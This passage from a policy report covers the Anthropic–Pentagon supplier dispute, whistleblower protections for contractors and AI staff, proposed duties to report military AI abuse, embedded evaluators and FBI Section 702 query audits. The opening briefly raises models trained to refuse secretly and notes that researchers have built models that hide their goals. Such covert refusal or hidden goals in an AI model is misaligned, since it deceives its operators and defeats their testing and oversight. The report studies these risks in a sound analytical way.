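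Katsas's concern is harder to dismiss than the memo's, because a company that cannot access a model after delivery could still train the next one to refuse secretly. Lin noted that the Pentagon and outside cloud companies test each model before using it, and found nothing in the government's record to explain why testing would miss such a change. But tests can fail, since researchers have already built models that hide their goals. Neither ruling cites evidence that Anthropic had trained a model to refuse secretly or planned to.

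On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). A bipartisan group of 17 former officials supported a rehearing (Vincent, 2026, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider*). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it. In early December, the second designation therefore still appeared to be in force, and Lin's ruling against the first still stood.

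### Whether the Pentagon lost anything

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Trump's order. The contract language it published allowed use for all lawful purposes, with limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons that were largely tied to existing law and Pentagon policy. Amodei told his staff in a leaked memo that the agreed "safety layer" was "safety theater". Grok also went into military use, and Hegseth's January order implies that xAI's contract allows any lawful use.

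Michael told reporters that about 90 percent of the classified work, including all the work on Maven, had moved to other suppliers by 10 September. He said Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" and found Grok much faster (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). In early October, BBC News Mundo's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026) reported that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools. Palantir's chief technology officer said the change had no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*).

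Michael and Palantir both had reasons to play down any loss. One official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home could replace four hours on government systems, but attributed the difference to the limits of GenAI.mil, which could not build agents or work inside an email inbox. The government's interest in Mythos, a model Anthropic announced in April, is better evidence that the company still had something the government wanted. The court order cites news reports that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, had begun to deploy it.

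Moving to other suppliers took about seven months. During that time the Pentagon kept using Claude, including in Maven when the war with Iran began, the day after Trump's order. Anthropic's refusal led to months of work for the Pentagon, but there is no public evidence that it stopped an operation, or that the Pentagon had tried to use Claude for either prohibited purpose.

### Whether a company should have a veto

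The case for a supplier's veto rests partly on what suppliers know. Anthropic had tested Claude and was well placed to judge whether it was reliable enough to control a weapon. A cloud company's records can reveal a pattern that no single analyst in the customer's agency would see. Unlike a soldier, a supplier can't be court-martialed for refusing, and its refusal can cover every unit that uses its product.

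Hegseth replied that Anthropic wanted "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Voters can't remove a chief executive as they can a president, and a company could use the same power to obstruct a lawful policy, perhaps by refusing to help defend an ally whose government it disliked. A model that refuses unexpectedly might also endanger the troops relying on it. Lawfare found serious legal problems with the designation but agreed that Claude raised concerns about the vendor's reliability.

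Both sides accept that a company may decline to sell. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supported the Pentagon in court, says so in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), but he objects to a supplier keeping control over lawful military uses of a system the military depends on. Lin likewise said that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier. They disagree about whether a company can supply the military while keeping its own conditions.

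Fixed limits in a contract are easier to defend than a right to intervene case by case. The government knows the limits before it signs and can plan around them, whereas an officer who has to telephone a company during an attack can't plan around its answer. Fixed limits still let a private firm restrict lawful acts, but only if the government agrees. Congress could write the same limits into law, which would give them democratic authority and apply them to every supplier.

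A refusal can also be very expensive. Anthropic feared losing billions of dollars in 2026 revenue, and more than 100 business customers contacted it, worried about the government's measures. Groups representing other government contractors told the court that their members feared similar treatment. Lin's ruling gives companies some protection. But her free-speech finding rested on Anthropic's public criticism, so a firm that refused quietly might not be able to rely on that finding.

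The government can reduce a supplier's leverage by using several suppliers, even if it does so for a sensible reason. Michael called it a mistake to have relied on one model, because another company might take the lead. If each supplier had an independent 50 percent chance of refusing an unlawful use, a government with one supplier would be blocked half the time. A government with four interchangeable suppliers would be blocked only if all four refused, a chance of about 6 percent. That chance would be lower still if the government also favoured companies that accept its terms.

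Refusal by several companies would be more effective if their employees acted together. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket for *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. But they filed it in a personal capacity, and their employers remained Pentagon suppliers.

A supplier that wants to refuse must first know how the government is using its product. Microsoft could check its own storage records after journalists told it where to look. Anthropic had no comparable view of how Claude was used on classified networks, and would probably have learned of a prohibited use only if someone with access reported it.

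## Whistleblower law for government contractors and AI vendors

The person best placed to report that an agency is misusing a vendor's AI will often work for a contractor and lack a civil servant's job protections. American law protects contractors' employees from reprisal when they make a protected disclosure, which is a report that qualifies because of its content and its recipient. An employee who reports something true and important to the wrong person can therefore be left unprotected.

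### The two contractor statutes

Section 4701 of title 10 of the US Code covers contracts and grants from the Defense Department and NASA, and section 4712 of title 41 covers those from most other agencies. Both protect employees of contractors, subcontractors and grant recipients, as well as people who work under personal services contracts.

According to a fact sheet from the U.S. House of Representatives, these employees may report gross mismanagement of a federal contract or grant, gross waste of federal money, an abuse of authority or a violation of law connected with a contract or grant, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. They need only reasonably believe what they report, so an honest mistake does not remove their protection. But the statutes define abuse of authority narrowly, as an arbitrary use of power that is inconsistent with the agency's mission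 or with successful performance of the contract. So an abuse that the agency has made part of its mission may not qualify.

Employees can report misconduct to a member of Congress, a congressional committee, an inspector general or the Government Accountability Office. They can also report it to the federal employee who oversees the contract, a law enforcement agency, a court or a grand jury. Within the contractor or subcontractor, they must report it to someone whose job includes investigating or dealing with misconduct. The law does not protect disclosures to a journalist, an advocacy group or an ordinary co-worker.

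Someone who suffers a reprisal has three years to complain to the inspector general of the agency that awarded the contract. Unless the complaint is frivolous, describes nothing the law prohibits or repeats an earlier case, the inspector general must investigate and report within 180 days, or within a longer period if the complainant agrees. The head of the agency then has 30 days to grant or deny relief. If the agency head denies it or misses the deadline, the employee has two years to sue in a federal district court and can ask for a jury. An engineer who lost her job on 1 March and complained the same day might have to wait until late September before she could sue.

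The burden of proof favours the employee. She must show that her disclosure was probably a contributing factor in the reprisal, and she can do this by showing that her manager knew about the disclosure and acted soon afterwards. The employer must then prove that it would have taken the same action without the disclosure, and must do so by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in most civil cases. An employer who blames poor performance will therefore want records of it from before the disclosure.

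If the employee wins, the agency head can order the contractor to reinstate her with back pay and to pay damages and legal costs. The agency must go to court if the contractor disobeys, and the employee can join that case or bring her own.

This procedure works best when a contractor has cheated the government, because the agency then has good reason to help the person who reported it. It works less well when an employee has reported the agency itself, because the head of that agency makes the first decision about her job. Inspectors general are more independent, but the president can remove them, and President Trump removed more than a dozen at once in January 2025. The right to go to court may therefore be the most valuable part of these laws for someone who reports an agency.

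### Intelligence contracts and classified information

The two statutes do not protect disclosures about an intelligence agency's activities, or about anything a contractor's employee discovered while working for one. An engineer's rights can therefore depend on which office bought the software. In the Department of Homeland Security, for example, the Office of Intelligence and Analysis legally counts as an intelligence agency, but the immigration enforcement agency does not.

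Separate laws prohibit retaliation against employees of intelligence contractors, but they rely mainly on the executive branch for enforcement and do not offer the same access to a jury trial.

The contractor statutes give nobody a new right to disclose classified information, which limits whistleblowers even outside the intelligence agencies. An employee can report classified facts to someone with the necessary clearance, such as an investigator in an inspector general's office. If she gives them to a congressional aide who lacks that clearance, she may lose her protection and could face prosecution.

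### The bill to protect contractors who refuse

Both statutes currently protect people who report wrongdoing but not people who only refuse to take part in it. The July 2026 House text of the U.S. Congress' *Expanding Whistleblower Protections for Contractors Act of 2026* (2026) would amend both to prohibit reprisals against people for refusing orders that would require them to break a law, rule or regulation related to a contract or grant.

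The bill's disclosure clause protects anyone who "reasonably believes" that the information shows wrongdoing, but the refusal clause omits those words. An employee who refused an order of doubtful legality might therefore have to prove that it was unlawful, unless a court applied the reasonable-belief standard to refusals too.

The bill also covers officials who tell a contractor to punish a whistleblower. Under current law, a contractor may have a defence if the official's directive was binding and within the official's authority. The bill would end that defence by stating that no executive branch official has the authority to request a reprisal. Agency heads could propose discipline for an official who requested one, though this would help little if the request came from the agency head.

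Former employees would gain protection if they had reported or refused before losing their jobs. That clause would not cover someone who left first and reported later, as Ronald Ridenhour did over My Lai. Employers could no longer require staff to agree in advance to private arbitration of these disputes.

The bill would protect contracting companies as well as their staff. A small subcontractor might be able to argue that a larger firm had dropped it for reporting wrongdoing. However, the ban on reprisals refers to people being "discharged" or "demoted", which fits employees better than companies.

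A Senate committee's December 2025 version of U.S. Congress' *Expanding Whistleblower Protections for Contractors Act of 2025* (2025) would delete the exclusions for contractors doing intelligence work, but the July House text would keep them.

The Senate passed the first version of the contractor whistleblower bill on 29 April 2026 (Bill Sponsor, *Expanding Whistleblower Protections for Contractors Act of 2025*) and a second bill, S. 4631, in May. The House passed its own version by voice vote on 20 July (House Oversight Democrats, *Ranking Member Robert Garcia and Chairman James Comer Pass Bipartisan Bill*, 2026). The two chambers still had to reconcile their versions (FedManager, *Congress Approves Expanded Whistleblower Protections for Federal Contractors*).

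On 30 November the House took up the Senate's second bill. Bureaucracy Times' *Two New Senators, a Permitting Rule, and a Whistleblower Bill* (2026) reports that members of both parties spoke in favour and that supporters won the voice vote. Representative Grothman, who had moved the bill, then objected that too few members were present, which postponed the decision. Newsroom America's *House Returns Tuesday to Take Up Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act* (2026) listed the postponed vote for 1 December and described the bill as amended. The Senate would have to accept any House changes before the bill could go to the president. If the bill does not become law before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the next Congress.

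### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican who also co-sponsored the contractor bill, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with senators from both parties. It would protect current and former employees of AI companies, and their independent contractors, whether or not those companies sell to the government. It had not become law by July 2026, when two nonprofits, the AI Whistleblower Initiative and the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment, proposed amendments.

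The bill covers reports of any violation of federal law connected with the development, deployment or use of AI. It also covers reports that a company failed to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, regard this second category as the bill's most important feature, because the law often lags behind new technology. They imagine a company that releases a model it knows can plan devastating cyberattacks, with safeguards that its own staff think anyone could get around. The company might not have clearly broken any law, so without this provision, an employee who told the government could have no remedy if the company fired her.

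Employees could report to a regulator, the attorney general, another law enforcement agency, Congress or someone inside the company with authority to act. An employee who suffered retaliation could seek reinstatement, damages and double back pay. Contracts could not waive these rights, so a company could not enforce a confidentiality agreement against someone for making a protected disclosure.

In *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, which sets out the two nonprofits' amendments, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) support the bill but object to the phrase about failing to respond appropriately. They argue that under this wording an employee would have to prove both that the danger existed and that the company's response was inadequate, while the company could defend itself with almost any response, however superficial. They would protect reports of the danger itself.

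These amendments would also protect people who refuse an order they reasonably believe would require them to break federal law or a state law on AI. This wording is more generous than the contractor bill's because it would cover an employee who was reasonably mistaken about the law. Another amendment would protect people who lawfully help a colleague report.

Several of the proposals concern how employers can pressure AI staff in particular. A worker on a visa may lose the right to stay in the country along with the job, so the amendments would treat withdrawal of visa sponsorship as a possible reprisal. They would also explicitly include equity in back pay. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported figures that put median pay for engineers at Anthropic at about $557,000 a year, with 44 to 57 percent of it in equity. If half of an engineer's pay is equity and a court counts only the cash, double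 back pay just replaces what she lost.

Employees could also go public if official channels had failed, if they reasonably believed those channels would be futile, or if the danger was serious and imminent. They still could not make classified information public.

### California and the European Union

California's general whistleblower law protects employees who report what they reasonably believe is a violation of law and those who refuse to take part in one. Since 1 January 2024, the law has presumed retaliation when an employer punishes an employee within 90 days of a report, although the employer can rebut this. Gitau and colleagues want the same presumption in the federal AI bill.

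A newer California law, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It protects staff who manage serious safety risks at companies developing the most powerful models, and they can report some dangers even when no law has been broken. But the danger must be catastrophic, meaning roughly that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

The European Union's whistleblower directive, which member states had to write into national law by 17 December 2021, covers people who work for contractors, subcontractors and suppliers. It sometimes protects those who go to the press, for example after official channels have failed. Since 2 August 2026 it has also protected people who report breaches of the EU's AI Act. But it does not protect disclosures of classified information, and the AI Act does not apply to systems used only for military,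 defence or national security purposes.

### An engineer who finds a list of protesters

Suppose a US agency hires a large contractor to build a system that searches videos and social media posts for threats to public buildings. The contractor gives part of the work to a smaller firm and gets a language model through a cloud company. An engineer at the smaller firm checking the model's errors discovers that agency staff have changed its instructions. It now picks out people who attended lawful protests, whether or not they threatened anyone.

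If the agency does no intelligence work and nothing is classified, her safest course is probably to tell its inspector general or a member of Congress. The contractor statutes cover subcontractors' employees. She also has grounds to think the lists are unlawful, because the federal Privacy Act restricts government records of how people exercise their right to protest. If her firm fires her for reporting, she can file a complaint and later sue. The AI bill might give her a second claim, since it covers unlawful use of AI as well as its development.

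Her position is weaker if the lists may be lawful. The Privacy Act allows such records when they fall within an authorised law enforcement activity, and the agency's lawyers may have advised that these lists do. If she has read that advice, her employer could argue that she did not reasonably believe the lists broke the law. She could instead report the lists as a danger, but the contractor statutes cover only dangers to public health and safety, and the AI bill adds only national security. Neither mentions the harm to people who stay away from protests for fear of being listed.

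The engineer might prefer to warn the model's developer. If the developer's terms prohibit this use, it could threaten to withdraw the model, which might stop the lists faster than an investigation would. But the contractor statutes protect reports to certain people at "the contractor or subcontractor", and it is unclear whether that includes a developer that supplied its model through a cloud company. The AI bill protects reports within her own firm and to the government, so it probably would not protect a report to another company. She may therefore have to risk her job to give the developer the information it needs to refuse.

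Going to a journalist would be even riskier, because neither the contractor statutes nor the AI bill would protect her. Yet Microsoft acted against its Israeli military customer only after leaks to journalists. The amendment on public disclosure might protect her if the inspector general had ignored her report for a reasonable period.

Refusal may not be covered either. If her manager tells her to keep correcting the model's errors and she declines, the contractor bill would protect her only if the order required her to break the law. The agency is making the lists, and correcting a model's mistakes is probably not a violation in itself, even if it makes the lists more accurate.

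If an intelligence office had bought the system, neither contractor statute would protect her. The Senate committee's text would extend protection to her, but the July House text would not.

Someone further up the supply chain may have even less protection. An engineer at the developer might learn about the lists when a customer asks for technical help. The AI bill would cover that engineer if the use was unlawful, but the contractor statutes might not, depending on whether the developer counted as a subcontractor. Gitau and colleagues point to a similar gap for researchers at independent organisations that test models through unpaid partnerships with developers. These researchers have no employment relationship with the developer, so the AI bill might not protect them if the developer retaliated. The proposed amendments would cover anyone with access to a non-public AI system under a written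 agreement.

The agency could also get the engineer removed by suspending her security clearance, a power that the contractor bill barely limits. Her firm might then dismiss her only because it had no other work she could do. The bill's ban on requesting a reprisal might not apply, because no official would have asked the firm to do anything. A separate law prohibits revoking a clearance in retaliation, but courts have been very reluctant to review clearance decisions since the Supreme Court decided *Department of the Navy v. Egan* in 1988.

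### Why complaints fail

Many whistleblowers lose their cases because of whom they work for, before anyone decides whether their employer retaliated. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protects employees of listed companies who report fraud against shareholders. Two senators who had written that protection said the Labor Department's narrow reading of it had led to the dismissal of more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases by 2010. Gitau and colleagues recount that many failed because the employee worked for a private subsidiary of the listed company.

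Congress extended the law to subsidiaries that year, and the Supreme Court ruled in 2014 that it also protected employees of a listed company's contractors. The figures concern corporate fraud, so they do not measure how often complaints fail under the two contractor statutes, which already cover subcontractors. But AI projects often involve long chains of companies, and a similar dispute over who is covered could leave an engineer at the developer or a researcher who tests its models without protection.

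Financial whistleblowers also have an incentive that the engineer lacks. Bullock and Arnold report that the Securities and Exchange Commission has awarded more than $2.2 billion to at least 444 whistleblowers since 2012. The awards come from penalties on companies that broke securities law. When an agency misuses a system it has paid for, there may be no penalty to fund a reward.

### Objections to wider protection

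Employers have a legitimate interest in keeping trade secrets, and Bullock and Arnold accept that a very broad law could let a disgruntled employee pass valuable technical information to a competitor. They think the AI bill avoids this by limiting who can receive a report and requiring the danger to be substantial and specific. As of June 2025, they had seen no substantial industry opposition. Companies could comply simply by not retaliating, and the bill would not make them run tests or delay products.

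The proposed amendments would place a greater burden on companies. An organisation could be fined up to 1 percent of its worldwide annual revenue for each violation, which is up to $50 million for a company with revenue of $5 billion, and managers who deliberately retaliated could go to prison. An employee who expected to be dismissed for poor work might also file a report to benefit from the 90-day presumption. The employer could respond with earlier performance records but would still have to defend the case.

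Protecting public disclosure is harder to reconcile with trade secrets, because nobody can recover a secret once it is published. Trade secrets are a weak objection to protecting refusal, since an engineer can decline a task without revealing anything. Employers could still object that staff who misunderstand the law would delay legitimate work. The contractor bill's wording reduces that risk, but it also discourages people who suspect an order is unlawful and cannot yet prove it.

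## Proposals to make engineers and operators report abuse

Whistleblower laws forbid employers to punish an engineer who reports abuse, but they leave her free to say nothing. A duty to report makes silence an offence, for which she could lose her job, her licence or money. Lawmakers can place this duty on the engineer or on her company, and most recent proposals place it on the company.

A duty to report abuse can make reporting easier, because an engineer can tell her manager that she had no choice, which makes the report look less like disloyalty. But if she has already kept quiet for six months, reporting means admitting her own offence, unless the rule excuses late reports.

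Bullock and Arnold argue for a right to report because, they say, the people who helped create a model are often the only ones able to identify its risks. When software replaces the clerks who handled each case, the engineer who adjusts its instructions may be the only person left who can see that a list of "threats" is a list of protesters. The 13 AI whistleblowers behind a 2024 open letter, which Smulison recalls in *The Future of AI Regulation*, likewise asked for a "right to warn". The same argument can support a duty to report, because if only three people know what a system does, a right alone leaves the public depending on one of them choosing to report it.

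### Engineers' professional codes

The Association for Computing Machinery's 2018 code of ethics tells members to report signs that a system might cause harm. If their leaders do nothing, it may be necessary to "blow the whistle", though the code warns that misguided reports can also do harm. The code of the US National Society of Professional Engineers is stricter but narrower. Engineers must notify their employer or client and any other appropriate authority if they are overruled in a way that endangers life or property, so the duty would probably not cover a list of protesters.

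Neither code names an outside body that must investigate. The computing association can expel a member, but programmers do not need to belong to it. Licensing boards can punish licensed engineers, but few American programmers have a licence. The organisation that runs the US licensing exams dropped its software engineering exam in 2019, after only 81 people had taken it. A code can still help an engineer explain to colleagues why she objects, but it gives her little protection, and she faces little penalty under it if she stays silent.

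### Rules for civilian agencies

The EU's AI Act places its reporting duties on organisations. An agency that uses a high-risk system, such as one that decides who gets benefits, must assign trained people to oversee it, with the power to override it. If the agency discovers a serious incident, it must immediately tell the system's provider and then the national market surveillance authority. The provider must also report to that authority, normally within 15 days, then investigate and correct the fault. Serious incidents include deaths and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, so the Dutch benefits model that used nationality would probably have counted as one.

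The EU has postponed its high-risk rules for uses such as benefits and policing from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Public authorities have until August 2030 to bring existing systems into compliance. Police forces do not have to hand over sensitive operational data when they report, and the Act excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. Even where the Act applies, an official who notices discrimination has no personal duty to tell the regulator, and her agency decides whether an incident has occurred.

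American civilian agencies follow an April 2025 memo from the White House budget office. It covers "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a main basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies must test and monitor these systems, train their operators and give people a way to appeal. They must stop using any system that does not meet the requirements unless the agency's chief AI officer grants a waiver, which is reported to the budget office. The memo does not require engineers to report misuse to anyone outside the agency, and it excludes national security systems.

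### Proposals for military AI in 2026

Congress considered several reporting rules for military AI in 2026. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026) in June. In October she and Senator Jim Banks proposed the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act, which Vincent (2026) describes in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*. Senator Adam Schiff's HALO Act, the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), would give individuals a right to report. The House's annual defence bill includes a programme for reporting AI incidents. The law firm Wiley Rein analysed a draft of the programme in *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed For DOD* (2026).

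| Proposal | Who reports | Trigger | Recipient | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure and Accountable Military AI Act | Companies that supply the most advanced models | Theft, tampering, serious vulnerabilities, or behaviour such as deception | A Pentagon under secretary, within 72 hours or 7 days | The defence secretary notifies two congressional committees within 7 days |
| Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act | Companies with Pentagon AI deals worth at least $100 million | Security incidents, vulnerabilities, worrying model behaviour | The Pentagon, within 72 hours or 7 days | Companies also certify their security information at least every 90 days |
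| HALO Act | Anyone who builds, assesses, deploys or uses military or intelligence AI may report | Concerns about civil liberties, privacy, safety or breaches of the Act | "Relevant oversight officials" | The Pentagon investigates and takes corrective action |
| House defence bill, draft | Troops, civilian staff and contractors may report; it is unclear who must | Unintended harm, operation outside approved limits, poor performance, exploitable weaknesses | An official chosen by the defence secretary | The Pentagon tracks, analyses and fixes the problem |

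The two bills that impose a clear duty to report mostly protect the government from spies, faulty models and careless suppliers, and do little about abuse by the government itself. Gillibrand's June bill, for example, would require a company to report an "unauthorized alteration" of a model's instructions. If Pentagon officials authorised a change that made the model pick out protesters, the company would probably not have to report it. The House draft refers to "unintended harm", which does not describe deliberate abuse.

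The HALO Act comes closest to addressing abuse by officials. It would forbid the Pentagon to use AI to profile or track people solely because they had exercised their constitutional rights, and staff could report a breach. Sen. Schiff's office (2026) says the whistleblower section draws on an earlier National Security Memorandum on AI. But the promise of confidentiality "shall not extend to significant misconduct", including violations of law. This may mean only that whistleblowers cannot hide their own crimes. It could also deny them confidentiality when they most need it, to report crimes by others.

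Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) compares the Senate bills and finds that most would record technical failures, but few specifically require reports of civilian harm or overreliance on AI. A log of technical failures might have missed the Minab school strike, in which officers reportedly ignored the software's warnings.

None of these proposals appears to have become law by early December. The full House and a Senate committee had each passed a version of the annual defence bill by mid-October (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). Members were still arguing over an unrelated part of the bill on 12 November (Ioanes, 2026, *Democrats push to remove US-Israel tech measure from defense bill*). Congress usually settles on a final text in December or January.

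### Outside evaluators inside AI companies

AI companies have begun to admit outsiders who could notice what staff miss or will not report. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, would have access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) describes assessments by METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These groups also publish independently, within a scope agreed with OpenAI. OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

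Evaluators do not depend on the company for promotion, and they can compare what it tells regulators with its own test results. Gitau and colleagues suggest that evaluators might find that a company reported only its favourable results or designed a test that understates what a model can do. Evaluators might also discover that a company had trained a military version to refuse less, if the agreement covered that version.

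These evaluators are much less likely to see what a government does with a model. Anthropic's staff could not read the Pentagon's prompts on classified systems, so employee-like access would not reveal them either. Neither company has announced that its evaluators will observe government use. Anthropic compares the METR staff to the examiners regulators station in banks, but bank examiners have legal powers and METR is there by invitation. Evaluators would probably have to work inside the agency to witness government abuse, with security clearances and a right to report to Congress or a court.

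### Whether a duty makes people report

American history gives reasons to doubt that a duty to report works. US forces in Vietnam had a standing order to report suspected war crimes to their commanding officer, but no member of the two infantry companies reported My Lai, and they would have had to accuse the same commanders they were supposed to report to. Federal ethics rules have required civilian employees to disclose "waste, fraud, abuse, and corruption" since about 1990, but in the 2010 survey of federal employees, 35 percent of those who had seen illegal or wasteful activity told no one. The government seldom punishes employees for staying silent, so these cases show only that unenforced duties are weak.

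In *The Incentives Matrix* (2010), Yuval Feldman and Orly Lobel asked more than 2,000 employees to imagine finding misconduct at work under different legal rules, including protection from retaliation, a duty to report, fines and rewards. Offering money sometimes made people less willing to report, particularly when they already felt a strong moral reason to do so, and helped more when the misconduct troubled them less. This suggests that a duty combined with protection might suit obvious abuses, such as tracking protesters, better than a routine error in a benefits formula. But the participants were predicting their own behaviour, and people often overestimate how bravely they would act.

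*Motivating Whistleblowers* (2020), by Jeffrey Butler, Danila Serra and Giancarlo Spagnolo, describes a laboratory experiment with real money at stake. Rewards increased reporting and did not substantially weaken people's other motives. This makes the earlier warning about rewards less certain, though the students in the experiment were not risking their careers.

Child protection offers better evidence on how an enforceable duty works. In 2009 Western Australia began requiring doctors, nurses, teachers and police to report suspected child sexual abuse. Ben Mathews, Xing Ju Lee and Rosana Norman (2016) compared the three years before the law with the four years after. Reports from these professions rose from an average of 662 a year to 2,448, and the cases that investigators confirmed rose from 160 to 327. The duty apparently helped find twice as many abused children, with about 11 extra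 reports for each extra confirmed case.

The comparison with state AI is imperfect because teachers reported to a child protection agency that wanted to find abuse and was usually independent of the abuser. An engineer who must report a ministry's AI system to the same ministry is closer to the soldiers at My Lai, or to the Australian and Dutch officials whose managers set their warnings aside.

### Flooding, blame and secrecy

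Western Australia's investigators received a surge of reports, and the share they investigated fell in the first two years, then recovered. An agency that received a similar surge of AI reports without extra staff might miss the serious ones. Wiley Rein calls the House draft's definitions "incredibly broad" and warns that contractors may become reluctant to share unfinished models. A narrower trigger for reporting would help, such as a change that makes a system select people by their religion or politics. Companies could report ordinary faults separately.

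A penalty for silence could also fall on the wrong person. After a scandal, investigators may find an email showing that a junior engineer knew about a problem, but no record of the director who discouraged questions. The engineer would have broken the duty to report, while the director could claim ignorance. Lawmakers could reduce this risk by giving junior staff only a right to report and placing the duty on the managers who receive their warnings. The HALO Act takes a related approach to weapons by requiring a designated commander to answer for each attack or class of attacks, however much AI contributed.

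An engineer with a duty to report abuse could be punished for staying silent, but secrecy law can also punish her for reporting. Gillibrand's June bill avoids requiring companies to disclose classified information improperly. Any personal duty would need a similar rule and a named recipient with the right clearance. Staff also need to know that they may report. In August 2026 an inspector general found that the National Security Agency's confidentiality agreements lacked provisions on whistleblower rights (Wagner, 2026, *NSA's non-disclosure agreements lack whistleblower-rights provisions*). The administration was then considering a standard agreement for the whole government.

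A government could use reporting duties against whistleblowers. The Banks–Gillibrand bill would make companies tell the Pentagon who has access to their models' inner workings, to catch thieves and saboteurs. The aim is reasonable, but an engineer who copied documents as evidence of abuse might also look like an insider threat.

### Split tasks and automated engineers

A duty to report abuse has no effect if nobody knows enough to suspect it. Suppose one engineer links a database of faces to a camera network, a second adds a list of names, and a third writes software that sends alerts. Each job looks routine, but the combined system tracks a political party's members. None of the three engineers has to report it, because none has grounds to suspect abuse. If every new data link required a brief note on its purpose, an outside reviewer could work out what the combined system does, provided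 the notes were honest.

Automation also reduces the number of engineers who could report abuse. AI already writes most of the code at the leading AI companies, and a person who approves its work may read only a summary. Suppose forty engineers would each notice an abusive change and have an independent 5 percent chance of reporting it. The chance of at least one report is 87 percent. If four engineers supervising AI agents replace them, that chance falls to 19 percent, even if all four still notice the change. A duty to report that raised each person's chance to 20 percent would bring the chance of at least one report back up to only 59 percent. To match the original forty, each of the four would need a 40 percent chance of reporting.

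Gillibrand's June bill would require companies to report some of a model's new abilities to automate AI research, but not the loss of human engineers who understood a government system. A rule could instead require a named engineer to read and approve every change to such a system's instructions. But if agents produced hundreds of changes a day, the engineer could not check them all properly and would still take the blame for any that turned out to be unlawful.

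## What surveillance audits and query logs have revealed

An agency with few people left to notice abuse could rely on audit logs, which record who did what in a computer system, and when. Surveillance agencies and police forces have years of experience with logs of queries, which are searches of government or police databases, often for a named person. Staff have misused these searches to look up protesters, political donors and former girlfriends. Some of these cases were found through the logs, but others came to light only because someone spoke up.

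### How the FBI searches Section 702 data

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, added in 2008, lets US intelligence agencies collect the calls, emails and messages of foreigners abroad without a court order for each target. American phone and internet companies must hand over the material. The agencies had an estimated 349,823 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). The agencies may not target Americans, but when a target emails an American, they collect that email too.

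The FBI receives data on about 3 percent of the targets, those relevant to its own national security investigations. Its staff search the data by name, phone number, email address or keyword. A search that uses a term likely to identify a particular American or American company is called a US person query, and it does not need a warrant. The person searching must be looking for foreign intelligence, have specific facts suggesting the search will find some, and choose terms that will not bring up much else.

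Suppose an FBI agent investigating a foreign spy wants to search Section 702 data for an American businessman who met the spy. Under rules that Congress tightened in 2024, the agent first fills in a form and gets an FBI lawyer's approval. The system leaves out Section 702 data unless the agent chooses to include it. The agent also labels the search as one for an American and types in the facts that justify it. The system stores the search term, the date, the agent's identity and the written reason. A Justice Department lawyer checks that record within 180 days, and FBI auditors check it too.

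A search for a politician or journalist also needs the approval of the FBI's deputy director, which gives one senior official a chance to refuse. Paul Abbate, who held the post until January 2025, said he had turned down several such requests, some because of how they would look and others because the FBI could get the information less intrusively. The Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General could not check this for *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Querying Practices* (2025), because the FBI keeps no record of requests its deputy director rejects. The log therefore omits the best evidence of whether the deputy director examines requests before approving them.

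### The fall in improper searches

Until 2021 the FBI's systems searched Section 702 data by default, so staff looking for something else often searched it without realising. They could also run a "batch job", which searches for many people at once on a single justification, so one bad decision could produce thousands of improper searches.

The Justice Department's National Security Division reviewed samples of the FBI's queries and from about 2016 noticed that more of them were breaking the rules. It reported this to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, the secret court that approves the programme's procedures each year. In 2018 the court ruled that the FBI's practices violated the Constitution's protection against unreasonable searches. It noted that three other agencies made staff write down why they were searching for an American, while the FBI did not. The FBI then required a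 justification but let staff choose one from a menu. The court doubted that reviewers could learn much from these choices, and in 2021 the FBI made staff write the reason themselves.

A court opinion released in May 2023 disclosed about 278,000 improper searches. Staff had searched for people arrested during the protests of summer 2020, suspects in the January 2021 attack on the Capitol, members of Congress and more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. The inspector general's review describes many of the errors from these years as basic misunderstandings of the legal test, so the total does not measure deliberate abuse. But people searched for without good reason lost the same privacy whether the analyst made a mistake or broke the rules deliberately.

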